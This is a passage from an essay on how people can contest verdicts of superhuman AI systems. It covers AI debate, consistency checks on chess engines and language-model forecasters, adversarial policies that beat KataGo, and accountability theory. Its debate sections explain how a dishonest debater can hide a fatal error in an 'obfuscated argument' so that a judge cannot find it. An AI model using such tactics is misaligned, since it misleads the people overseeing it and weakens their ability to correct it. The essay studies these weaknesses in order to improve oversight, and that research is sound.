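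| B | C | Black wins | White wins |
| B | D | White wins | Black wins |

White can force a win by starting with B, because White then has a winning last move against either reply. Alice claims this and plays White, while Bob plays Black. Alice starts with B, Bob replies with D, and Alice goes left. The judge looks at one of the eight final positions and sees that White has won.

The judge can trust that position as evidence only if Bob was trying to beat Alice and was good enough to find a winning reply if one existed. White also wins after A, C and left, but only because C was a bad reply. Alice has to play well too. If she starts with A by mistake, Bob will reply D and win, and the judge will wrongly conclude that White had no forced win.

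Irving and colleagues suggest judging a Go move in the same way. One copy of AlphaZero plays the move, another replies, and they continue to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score. This would be of limited help with move 37 because KataGo rates several other moves about equally highly, so later mistakes could easily decide a single game. The novice would also learn only who won, not what the stone at P10 was for.

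Debate gives the judge a much better reason when it narrows a large claim to a small one. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total between two halves of the range. She has to add the extra prime to one of them. Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|
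| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and rules against her after checking one number instead of 100.

### What debate takes for granted

The prime-counting debate worked because the total was a sum of smaller totals, Bob could count primes, and the judge could do the last division. Many disputes lack at least one of these features.

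The theory assumes perfect play, which no real system achieves. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly perfect debaters would be honest too, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument". They suggest using the same network on both sides so that neither is stronger. But two copies may make the same mistakes, and if both overrate a position, neither will object. Training could also cycle. Both systems might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, and then one could start lying again.

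The judge also has to be able to settle the last step, which can be easy even in advanced mathematics. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice accepts that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. She then denies that the free functor is unique, and even a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that she is wrong.

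Other disputes come down to a small difference in probability. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. In some of the arguments they mapped, the largest remaining disagreement was between a probability of almost 100% and one of 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such points, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask.

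Finally, debaters must be able to break the claim into parts. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson. The rest of their confidence comes from experience, like the feeling for positions that Wu thinks nobody can put into words. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also concedes that few problems naturally take the form of a two-player game.

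### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano countered several dishonest tactics during their experiments. One was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They addressed this one with cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answers, and the opponent can show the judge any contradiction.

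They had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which. If he guesses one range, Alice splits it in two and he has to guess again. Unlike in the prime-counting debate, he can't tell which range contains the false claim.

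When Bob says that a long argument contains an error but can't find it, the judge can't simply reject the argument, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it, and otherwise can't tell the argument from a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such giveaway. The dishonest debater picked a plausible sub-claim that would support the wrong answer, then defended that sub-claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the errors were scattered among many reasonable-looking statements.

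A person may understand every step of an obfuscated argument and still be unable to contest it, because nobody can show them which step to challenge. Bob has a good reason to reject the conclusion, but the rules require him to find a flaw in the argument.

### Two redesigned debates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's answer is *doubly-efficient debate*, in which Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check every step and point to a bad one, and a person rules only on that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so for a long legal contract, people might need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

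The drawback is that the AI must write out its calculation in a form a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own calculation is short. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) therefore describes doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that avoids writing everything out. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They break that sub-claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

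Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. If a person finds the sub-claim true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9) = 0$$

Betting that the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average. Alice therefore can't benefit from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. Bob can take away most of her initial reward by rating her main claim as improbable, without having to say where the mistake is.

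Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this protocol. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is *stable*. And an honest Bob can, on average, hold off a dishonest Alice with effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion:

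$$\text{chance that the conclusion changes} \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

ε is the largest chance of error in any one part, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn 10 of the 40 to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study makes at most a 4% chance that the conclusion changes. In a chain of 1,000 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 1,000. A 0.1% chance of error in each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong.

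The protocol can therefore reject a correct argument if it is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge couldn't tell such an argument from a false one. Another limitation is that Bob's work includes a factor of 2³*q*, where the exponent is three times the number of sub-claims, *q*. With three sub-claims at each stage, the factor is 512, but with ten it is more than a billion. (The proof itself needed contesting. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, and three researchers who are now co-authors found the error and fixed it.)

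### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge in consultancy is in the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. Early experiments favoured debate, but the debaters could often see a text that was hidden from the judge, so debate might have helped only because one side quoted the right passage.

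In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues hid nothing from the judges. They collected 507 human judgements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who consulted a single adviser.

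This is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, to about 50%. The final scores correspond to 53 of 92 judges answering correctly after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultation. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. Combining several judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote gave a better result, 65.3%.

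AI judges benefited less. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a wrong minority. In panels of different models, those in a wrong minority switched more often.

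Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what makes the difference. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which makes the comparison with a single adviser fairer. The scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

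| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over a single adviser (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once a critic joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

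They also found that later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On these tasks, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, which might be a counterexample that made the program fail.

Very weak judges may do better when their advisers collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made the stronger ones slightly worse. It also gives the advisers more control over what the judge hears, because once they agree on an answer, no rival is left to point out a mistake they share.

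### Chess players with lying advisers

A forum user called Zane organised a test of whether stronger chess players could fool a weaker one. *AI debate* describes the test as a kind of AI debate. In each game, three stronger players advised a weaker one against a computer, and two of the advisers were secretly trying to make the weaker player lose.

The first player won. The liars gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to earn trust, and one of them talked the player out of an inferior queen move that the honest adviser had suggested. Later, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but everyone found this suspicious and the player refused. At the end, the player thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser.

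The second player, who was new to chess and had much stronger advisers, lost. The decisive mistake was capturing a rook in the corner, which one of the liars recommended and the honest adviser called a terrible blunder. Time was short, and the player took the rook at once. The advisers could discuss hardly anything beyond the next move or two, so they mostly argued from general principles, which are easy to cite for either side.

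Two games are weak evidence. The novice was also confused about chess notation and didn't realise there were two liars. The set-up was harsher than a debate, because the liars outnumbered the honest adviser. But the second game suggests how debate could fail when the gap in skill is wide, because a demonstration that the rook capture loses is useful only to a player who can follow it to the end.

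### Who is contesting the verdict?

In a debate, a machine finds the objection and a person only rules on it. On one view, the person is still contesting the verdict, because a reason's origin doesn't affect how good it is. A judge can check that 7 divides 91 without trusting whoever suggested 7. Human judges and juries also depend on lawyers and expert witnesses to raise objections that they would not have found themselves. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes that every answer people rely on will come down to something "in which the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The machines would then be tools for reaching that understanding.

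The opposing view is that authority has passed from the judge to the advisers. They decide which of many possible disputes the judge sees, and a judge who can't follow the dispute may simply side with whoever seems more capable. *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes a similar arrangement in freestyle chess, where people play with the help of programs. When two programs disagreed about the best move, a human much weaker than either could choose between them, though it is hard to say how much of the resulting move was the human's.

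*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that people who seem to be supervising a machine may mostly be deferring to it. An earlier study had reported that people who questioned a chatbot outscored both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's transcripts and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

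This strategy can produce a good score without any scrutiny. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and a chatbot is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 30% plus three quarters of the remaining 70%, or 82.5%. But the person has caught errors only on questions they could have answered alone, and a superhuman system would make few errors on those questions.

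In a new experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a chatbot alone got 75% of difficult questions right. People who could question it got 69%, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer got 73%. They didn't test longer debates. In their main study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Nor may any person be judging when a verdict matters. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training and note that a trained system can give its answer without a debate. In doubly-efficient debate, the machines still debate after training, but no person judges them, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw. The people who judged debates during training may have influenced the system's behavior, but they never considered the later user's question.

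Each view fits a different outcome of a debate. When Bob makes an objection that the judge can confirm, the judge has a reason to reject Alice's argument and doesn't need to trust either machine. When Bob finds nothing, the judge knows only that a capable rival looked for a mistake and failed. This can be strong evidence, depending on how good Bob is at finding mistakes and whether he shares Alice's blind spots. A city that keeps its bridge open because a second system found no danger still has to trust that system's record.

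## Testing a verdict without following its reasons

Suppose a system advises a city that its bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries. An engineer then asks it about 30-tonne lorries of the same design, and it answers that the bridge is unsafe. She may not know how much the bridge can carry, and she hasn't seen the reasons for either answer. She still knows that at least one answer is wrong, because a bridge that can hold the heavier lorry can hold the lighter one.

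Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of test into a general method. They write a consistency rule as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

The *x*s are questions and *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to each. *P* is a relation between the questions, such as "the lorry in the second question is lighter". *Q* is a relation that the correct answers must have when *P* holds, such as "if the bridge is safe for the first lorry, it is safe for the second". The person needs to be able to check *P* and *Q*, but doesn't need to know the correct answer to any question. If *P* holds between the questions but *Q* doesn't hold between the system's answers, at least one of those answers is wrong.

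### Two evaluations of one chess position

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. Like AlphaZero, it scores positions from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). They used four rules that an amateur can understand:

- *Forced moves:* if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- *Board transformations:* if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
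- *Position mirroring:* if White and Black swap set-ups, the player with the same prospects as before should get the same evaluation.
- *Recommended moves:* the evaluation should hardly change when the engine plays the move it rates best.

The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
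|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is the difference between a dead draw and a position halfway to a certain win. Such gaps were rare, but rotating or mirroring the board could change the player's estimated winning chances by up to 69%.

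An inconsistency also shows how large the mistake must be. Suppose an engine gives a player an 80% chance of winning on one board and 20% on an equivalent one. If *a* and *b* are the two estimates and *y* is the correct figure for both boards, then

$$|a - b| \le |a - y| + |b - y|$$

The two errors add up to at least 60 percentage points, so one of them is at least 30. But the comparison doesn't show which estimate is worse. The correct figure could be 80%, 20% or something in between, or it could be 95%, which would make both too low. Averaging them would be no safer than picking one.

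In one position from a master-level game, people could also see why a verdict was wrong. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8, but after that move its estimate fell to 0%. The inconsistency gave people a reason to look at the position again, and they could then see that the move had given White a chance to checkmate.

An engine can give equivalent positions very different evaluations and still recommend a good move. It might score a position at 0.6 and its mirror image at 0.1, yet choose the same move on both boards, so someone who wants to dispute the move has to test the move itself.

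Leela searched only 400 positions for each evaluation in the main tests. Giving it eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies to look for worse ones. It found up to nine times as many very large inconsistencies as random sampling. Stockfish also broke the consistency rules, although its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

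### Forecasts and bail decisions

People can't grade a forecast until the outcome is known, but they can check beforehand whether several forecasts are consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 this way, two older language models that were not superhuman forecasters. The researchers scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

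| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule connects the chance of *A* given *B* with the chance of *B* given *A*:

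$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

GPT-4's 58.8% looks worse than it is because the score for this rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides. If the sides are 0.20 and 0.15, the difference is only 0.05, but the score is 0.22, which counts as a strong violation. Under the rule about opposites, a pair of forecasts that added up to 105% would score just 0.05.

Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Its strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations involving reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Training a system to pass the tests people know about may therefore leave it just as inconsistent elsewhere.

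Paleka, Tramèr and other colleagues returned to forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), where they measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bridge will close next year and a 60% chance that it won't. By these estimates, the model should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge closes, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it stays open. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.20, pays out one dollar whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents.

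They found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore useful evidence about a forecaster while people wait for outcomes, but it can't replace the outcomes. A model that answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would obey the rules about opposites, rewording and Bayes, but its answers would contain no information about the future.

The legal tests in the 2023 study show why it matters that an inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made their criminal records clearly better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version of the same person with a worse record. A defence lawyer could argue that the real suspect should therefore have got bail. A prosecutor could answer that the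 model was right to refuse the real suspect bail and wrong to grant it to the imaginary one. The inconsistency doesn't support either argument over the other.

Anyone who uses such a test must also be able to defend its rule. Fluri and colleagues tested another model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. They checked the rewordings by hand but acknowledge that some might have changed the meaning, which could justify a different verdict. The loan applicants with repayment chances of 20% and 26% raised a similar difficulty because they were alike but not equivalent.

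### Beating a program that is usually right

People have also exposed mistakes in superhuman Go programs by beating them. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its 2016 match with Lee Sedol, after Lee played move 78. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* calls it the most celebrated move in modern Go. Hassabis wrote that day that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and the estimate didn't collapse until around move 87.

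So for about eight moves, a spectator who trusted AlphaGo's record would have believed that it was winning when it was not. Later analysis found a reply to Lee's move that would have kept AlphaGo ahead, so the move did not prove that AlphaGo had been losing all along. Lee was still behind when he set a problem that a far more reliable player failed to solve.

Nobody could reuse move 78 in another game, but researchers later found a weakness in KataGo that people could exploit repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it would have lost to ordinary amateurs.

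In its best-known strategy, the adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the improved version, and it won 91% of the games. They also tried training a program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network, but new attackers beat both. The defences have since improved. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026, says that anyone who tries the ring against KataGo now will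 fail. He expects that many other weaknesses remain, and says they may be much harder for people to understand.

The ring gave people a contestable reason for the opposite verdict, which is much more than an inconsistency. An amateur who can't dispute KataGo's judgement of a quiet opening can count the empty points next to the ring, show that it has no escape, and capture it. But it took a machine to find the weakness, and there had been no sign of it in thousands of KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents.

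Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo in July 2026 is much weaker evidence that the program makes mistakes, although people celebrated it as a human victory. Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

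Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls this the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, which 서울신문 (2026), in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, credits to his strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory.

Shin's victories don't prove that any of KataGo's moves was wrong, because with an 18-point start he could have won even if KataGo had found the best move every time. Live in the Future subtracts his results from the handicap and estimates that KataGo outplayed him by more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and 7 in the third. It concludes that KataGo's advantage depends on how the human plays. Three games can't establish that, and Morse says Shin gave up some points in the last game to keep the position simple.

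KataGo's settings may also have helped Shin. Morse believes the organisers had turned off a mode that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Shin says beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the decider, presumably a program's estimate. Yet Morse says that professionals with the same handicap win only about 10% of their casual games against FineArt, another strong program. Both figures could be right, because a program's estimate, like Stockfish's, is about games between programs. A person who loses from a "99%" position hasn't shown that the evaluation was wrong.

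Shin's commentaries on his own world championship games are better evidence that he can dispute individual verdicts. In them, he sometimes gives KataGo's recommendation, calls it an error and names a move he thinks is correct. Morse has tried this with less success. He once thought KataGo had missed a clever move 50 moves ahead, but the program's records showed that its search had found the move and allowed it as the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point.

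### When strong systems disagree

A person who can't judge a verdict may be able to ask another system to check it. If an equally strong system disagrees with the verdict, that is a much better reason to stop and check than disagreement from a weaker judge, which is poor evidence against a strong system.

Suppose two systems each answer 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The table compares what happens when their mistakes are independent with what happens when they make two thirds of their mistakes on the same questions.

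| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 94.09% | 96% |
| One right, one wrong | 5.82% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 0.09% | 2% |
| Chance that a given system is wrong when they disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that both are wrong when they agree | 0.1% | 2% |

When the systems disagree, the chance that a given system is wrong rises from 3% to 50%. This holds in both columns, because each system is equally likely to be the one that erred. When they agree, an error is very unlikely if their mistakes are independent, but if they share most of their mistakes, the risk only falls from 3% to 2%. Two systems trained on the same data could easily give the same wrong answer.

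A third equally good system could break the tie. If all three make mistakes independently and two outvote the other, the majority is right 97% of the time. This is one of the few tests here that can support the opposite verdict. But that support rests only on the systems' track records, so a person who asks why the bridge is unsafe will learn only that two of the three systems gave that verdict.

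Disagreement means less when a question has several good answers. During the second game of Shin's match, people at home ran copies of KataGo for longer than the 20 seconds allowed and got different moves. Some viewers found this suspicious. Morse was reluctant to call the original moves mistakes, though he thought they might have slightly lowered KataGo's chances. To contest a move this way, a person needs the other program to rate it as clearly worse, as well as to prefer something else. (Banks face a version of the same problem when equally accurate models disagree about an applicant.)

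### What a track record can support

All these comparisons rely on numbers like 97%, which come from a record of past verdicts. If the new question resembles the old ones and nothing else is known about it, a system that was right 97 times in 100 deserves roughly that much confidence. But its accuracy can differ greatly between kinds of case, and an overall figure doesn't show those differences.

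Suppose 95% of a system's past questions concerned ordinary steel bridges, and it got 99% of those right. The other 5% concerned unusual designs, and it got 59% of those right. Its overall record is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.59 = 0.97$$

The 97% figure would badly mislead a city with an unusual bridge, since the system is wrong about such bridges 41% of the time. KataGo earned its record in ordinary games, and its opponents exploited the same difference by steering play into positions that hardly ever occur in such games.

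Records are also poor evidence about rare errors. If a system has made no mistakes in *n* independent verdicts, the highest error rate *p* that remains reasonably plausible, by the usual 5% standard, comes from

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred verdicts without a mistake are therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%. The system would have to give about 30,000 verdicts without a mistake to show that its error rate is below one in 10,000, and no city has that many bridges. Leela's inconsistencies of more than 0.5 after forced moves occurred about once in 10,000 positions. Someone who tested 1,000 such positions would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

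Such errors can go undetected in game results, because a result scores the whole game. An engine can misjudge a position and still improve its record by winning, either because its opponent fails to exploit the mistake or because the mistake was too small to change the result.

Other outcomes arrive late or never. A forecast about 2040 can't count toward a system's record for years, and by then the developers will have replaced the system. Fluri and colleagues note that if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. Likewise, if a city closes every bridge that the system calls dangerous, it never learns which of them would have stood. It learns only about the bridges that stayed open, so a system that called far too many bridges dangerous could still have a perfect record.

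Consistency checks can provide some evidence while outcomes are missing, but they too become less reliable when people act on the verdicts. A forecast that a bridge will fail may lead the city to repair it, which makes failure less likely. Two forecasts can then differ because people would respond to them differently, and Fluri and colleagues say their method doesn't yet account for this.

### What a failed test justifies

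The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat a reason for a belief. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If a trustworthy friend says it is white, you have a rebutting defeater. If you discover that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting one, because the wall would look red whatever its colour.

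The conflicting answers about lorries are an undercutting defeater. The engineer can no longer rely on the system's advice about either weight, but she has no new reason to think the bridge is weak or strong. She could ask the system to explain the conflict or put the question to another system. She could also test the bridge itself by loading it gradually and measuring how far it bends.

While the system's approval for 40 tonnes is suspended, the city must still either let the lorries cross or send them another way. If a detour adds an hour and a collapse could kill people, an unexplained conflict is enough reason to close the bridge to lorries for a week. It may not be enough if the lorries are carrying oxygen to the only hospital across the river.

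The size of the inconsistency matters too. A fifth of Leela's evaluations changed by more than 0.05 when the board was rotated, so a rule that suspended a verdict after any inconsistency would suspend many sound ones. Someone who disliked a verdict could also keep rewording the question until the system gave an inconsistent answer. The city would do better to decide in advance which tests it will run and how large an inconsistency should trigger an inspection.

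## Whether answerability requires reasons

A system's advice to a city about a bridge may pass every consistency test and still come without a reason. Whether the system has accounted for that advice depends on what accounting for a verdict involves, and political scientists and moral philosophers have given different answers to that question.

### Answering to someone and answering for a judgement

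Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be bad publicity, or a veto that blocks or amends the decision. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because there may be no particular forum that examines it.

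Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that people can sensibly be asked to justify, and so are answerable for, whatever reflects their judgements about reasons, including most of their beliefs and emotions. "Why did you close the bridge?" is a request for a justification, whereas "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause, because nobody's height reflects a judgement. A person can be answerable in this sense even if nobody is in a position to ask for a justification.

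Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, whose own *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) separates three kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. One of his examples is a mother who can't stop caring about her son, a serial killer. Shoemaker thinks her care reflects on who she is, but that it is pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith replies that the mother could point to reasons, such as their shared history, and that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. The dispute makes little difference to a machine's verdicts, because if they reflect any of Shoemaker's three qualities, they reflect judgement.

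Bovens's account fits a system acting for a principal better than Smith's does, because it involves a particular questioner who can act on the reply. A city can question a program and block its advice without deciding whether the program is morally responsible for anything. But the city would still need Smith's distinction to reject a printout of the network's calculations as an answer.

Bovens was writing about officials, who can lose their careers. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies similar conditions to AI and finds that people too often can't question today's systems, let alone sanction them. Another possibility is to make a person answer instead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies Smith's idea to people who direct AI agents and says they must be able to justify the agenda they set. Having to give reasons is different from being blamed, and a good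 justification or excuse prevents blame. But a mayor who relies on a superhuman system's verdict that a bridge is unsafe can justify that reliance by citing the system's record, and still may not be able to say why the bridge is unsafe.

### An argument in four steps

These ideas lead to an argument that some superhuman systems cannot be answerable:

1. A system is answerable for a verdict only if its principal can demand its reasons and reject the verdict when they fail.
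2. The principal can do this only if they can assess the reasons.
3. For some superhuman verdicts, there are no reasons that the principal can assess.
4. The system is therefore not answerable for those verdicts, however good its results.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. It concerns only single verdicts, so a city could still ask why a system's accuracy fell last year and replace the system if the answer is poor.

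One challenge is that people sometimes have to answer for things they did for no reason. *Answerability without reasons* argues that answerability is fundamentally about practical standards. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, asking for the surgeon's reason is pointless, but the surgeon still has to answer for the mistake because surgeons are supposed to count their sponges. A city could likewise ask whether a system used the latest sensor readings. Such questions help when the system has broken a standard, but not when it has followed every procedure and the city wants to know whether the verdict is right.

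### Whether good results are enough

A more serious challenge is that a system with good enough results doesn't owe anyone reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended obeying an authority whose reasoning you can't follow. In his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Drivers have reason to stay off dangerous bridges, so if a system is much better than they are at spotting them, drivers should obey its closures. Raz added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, which rules out some personal choices. When both conditions hold, the driver should act on the directive instead of their own view of the bridge.

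*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which sets out these conditions, points out that this authority is over what people do. An authority on what is true gives people reasons to believe something. A system that proves theorems has only the second kind of authority, but a system that closes bridges has both.

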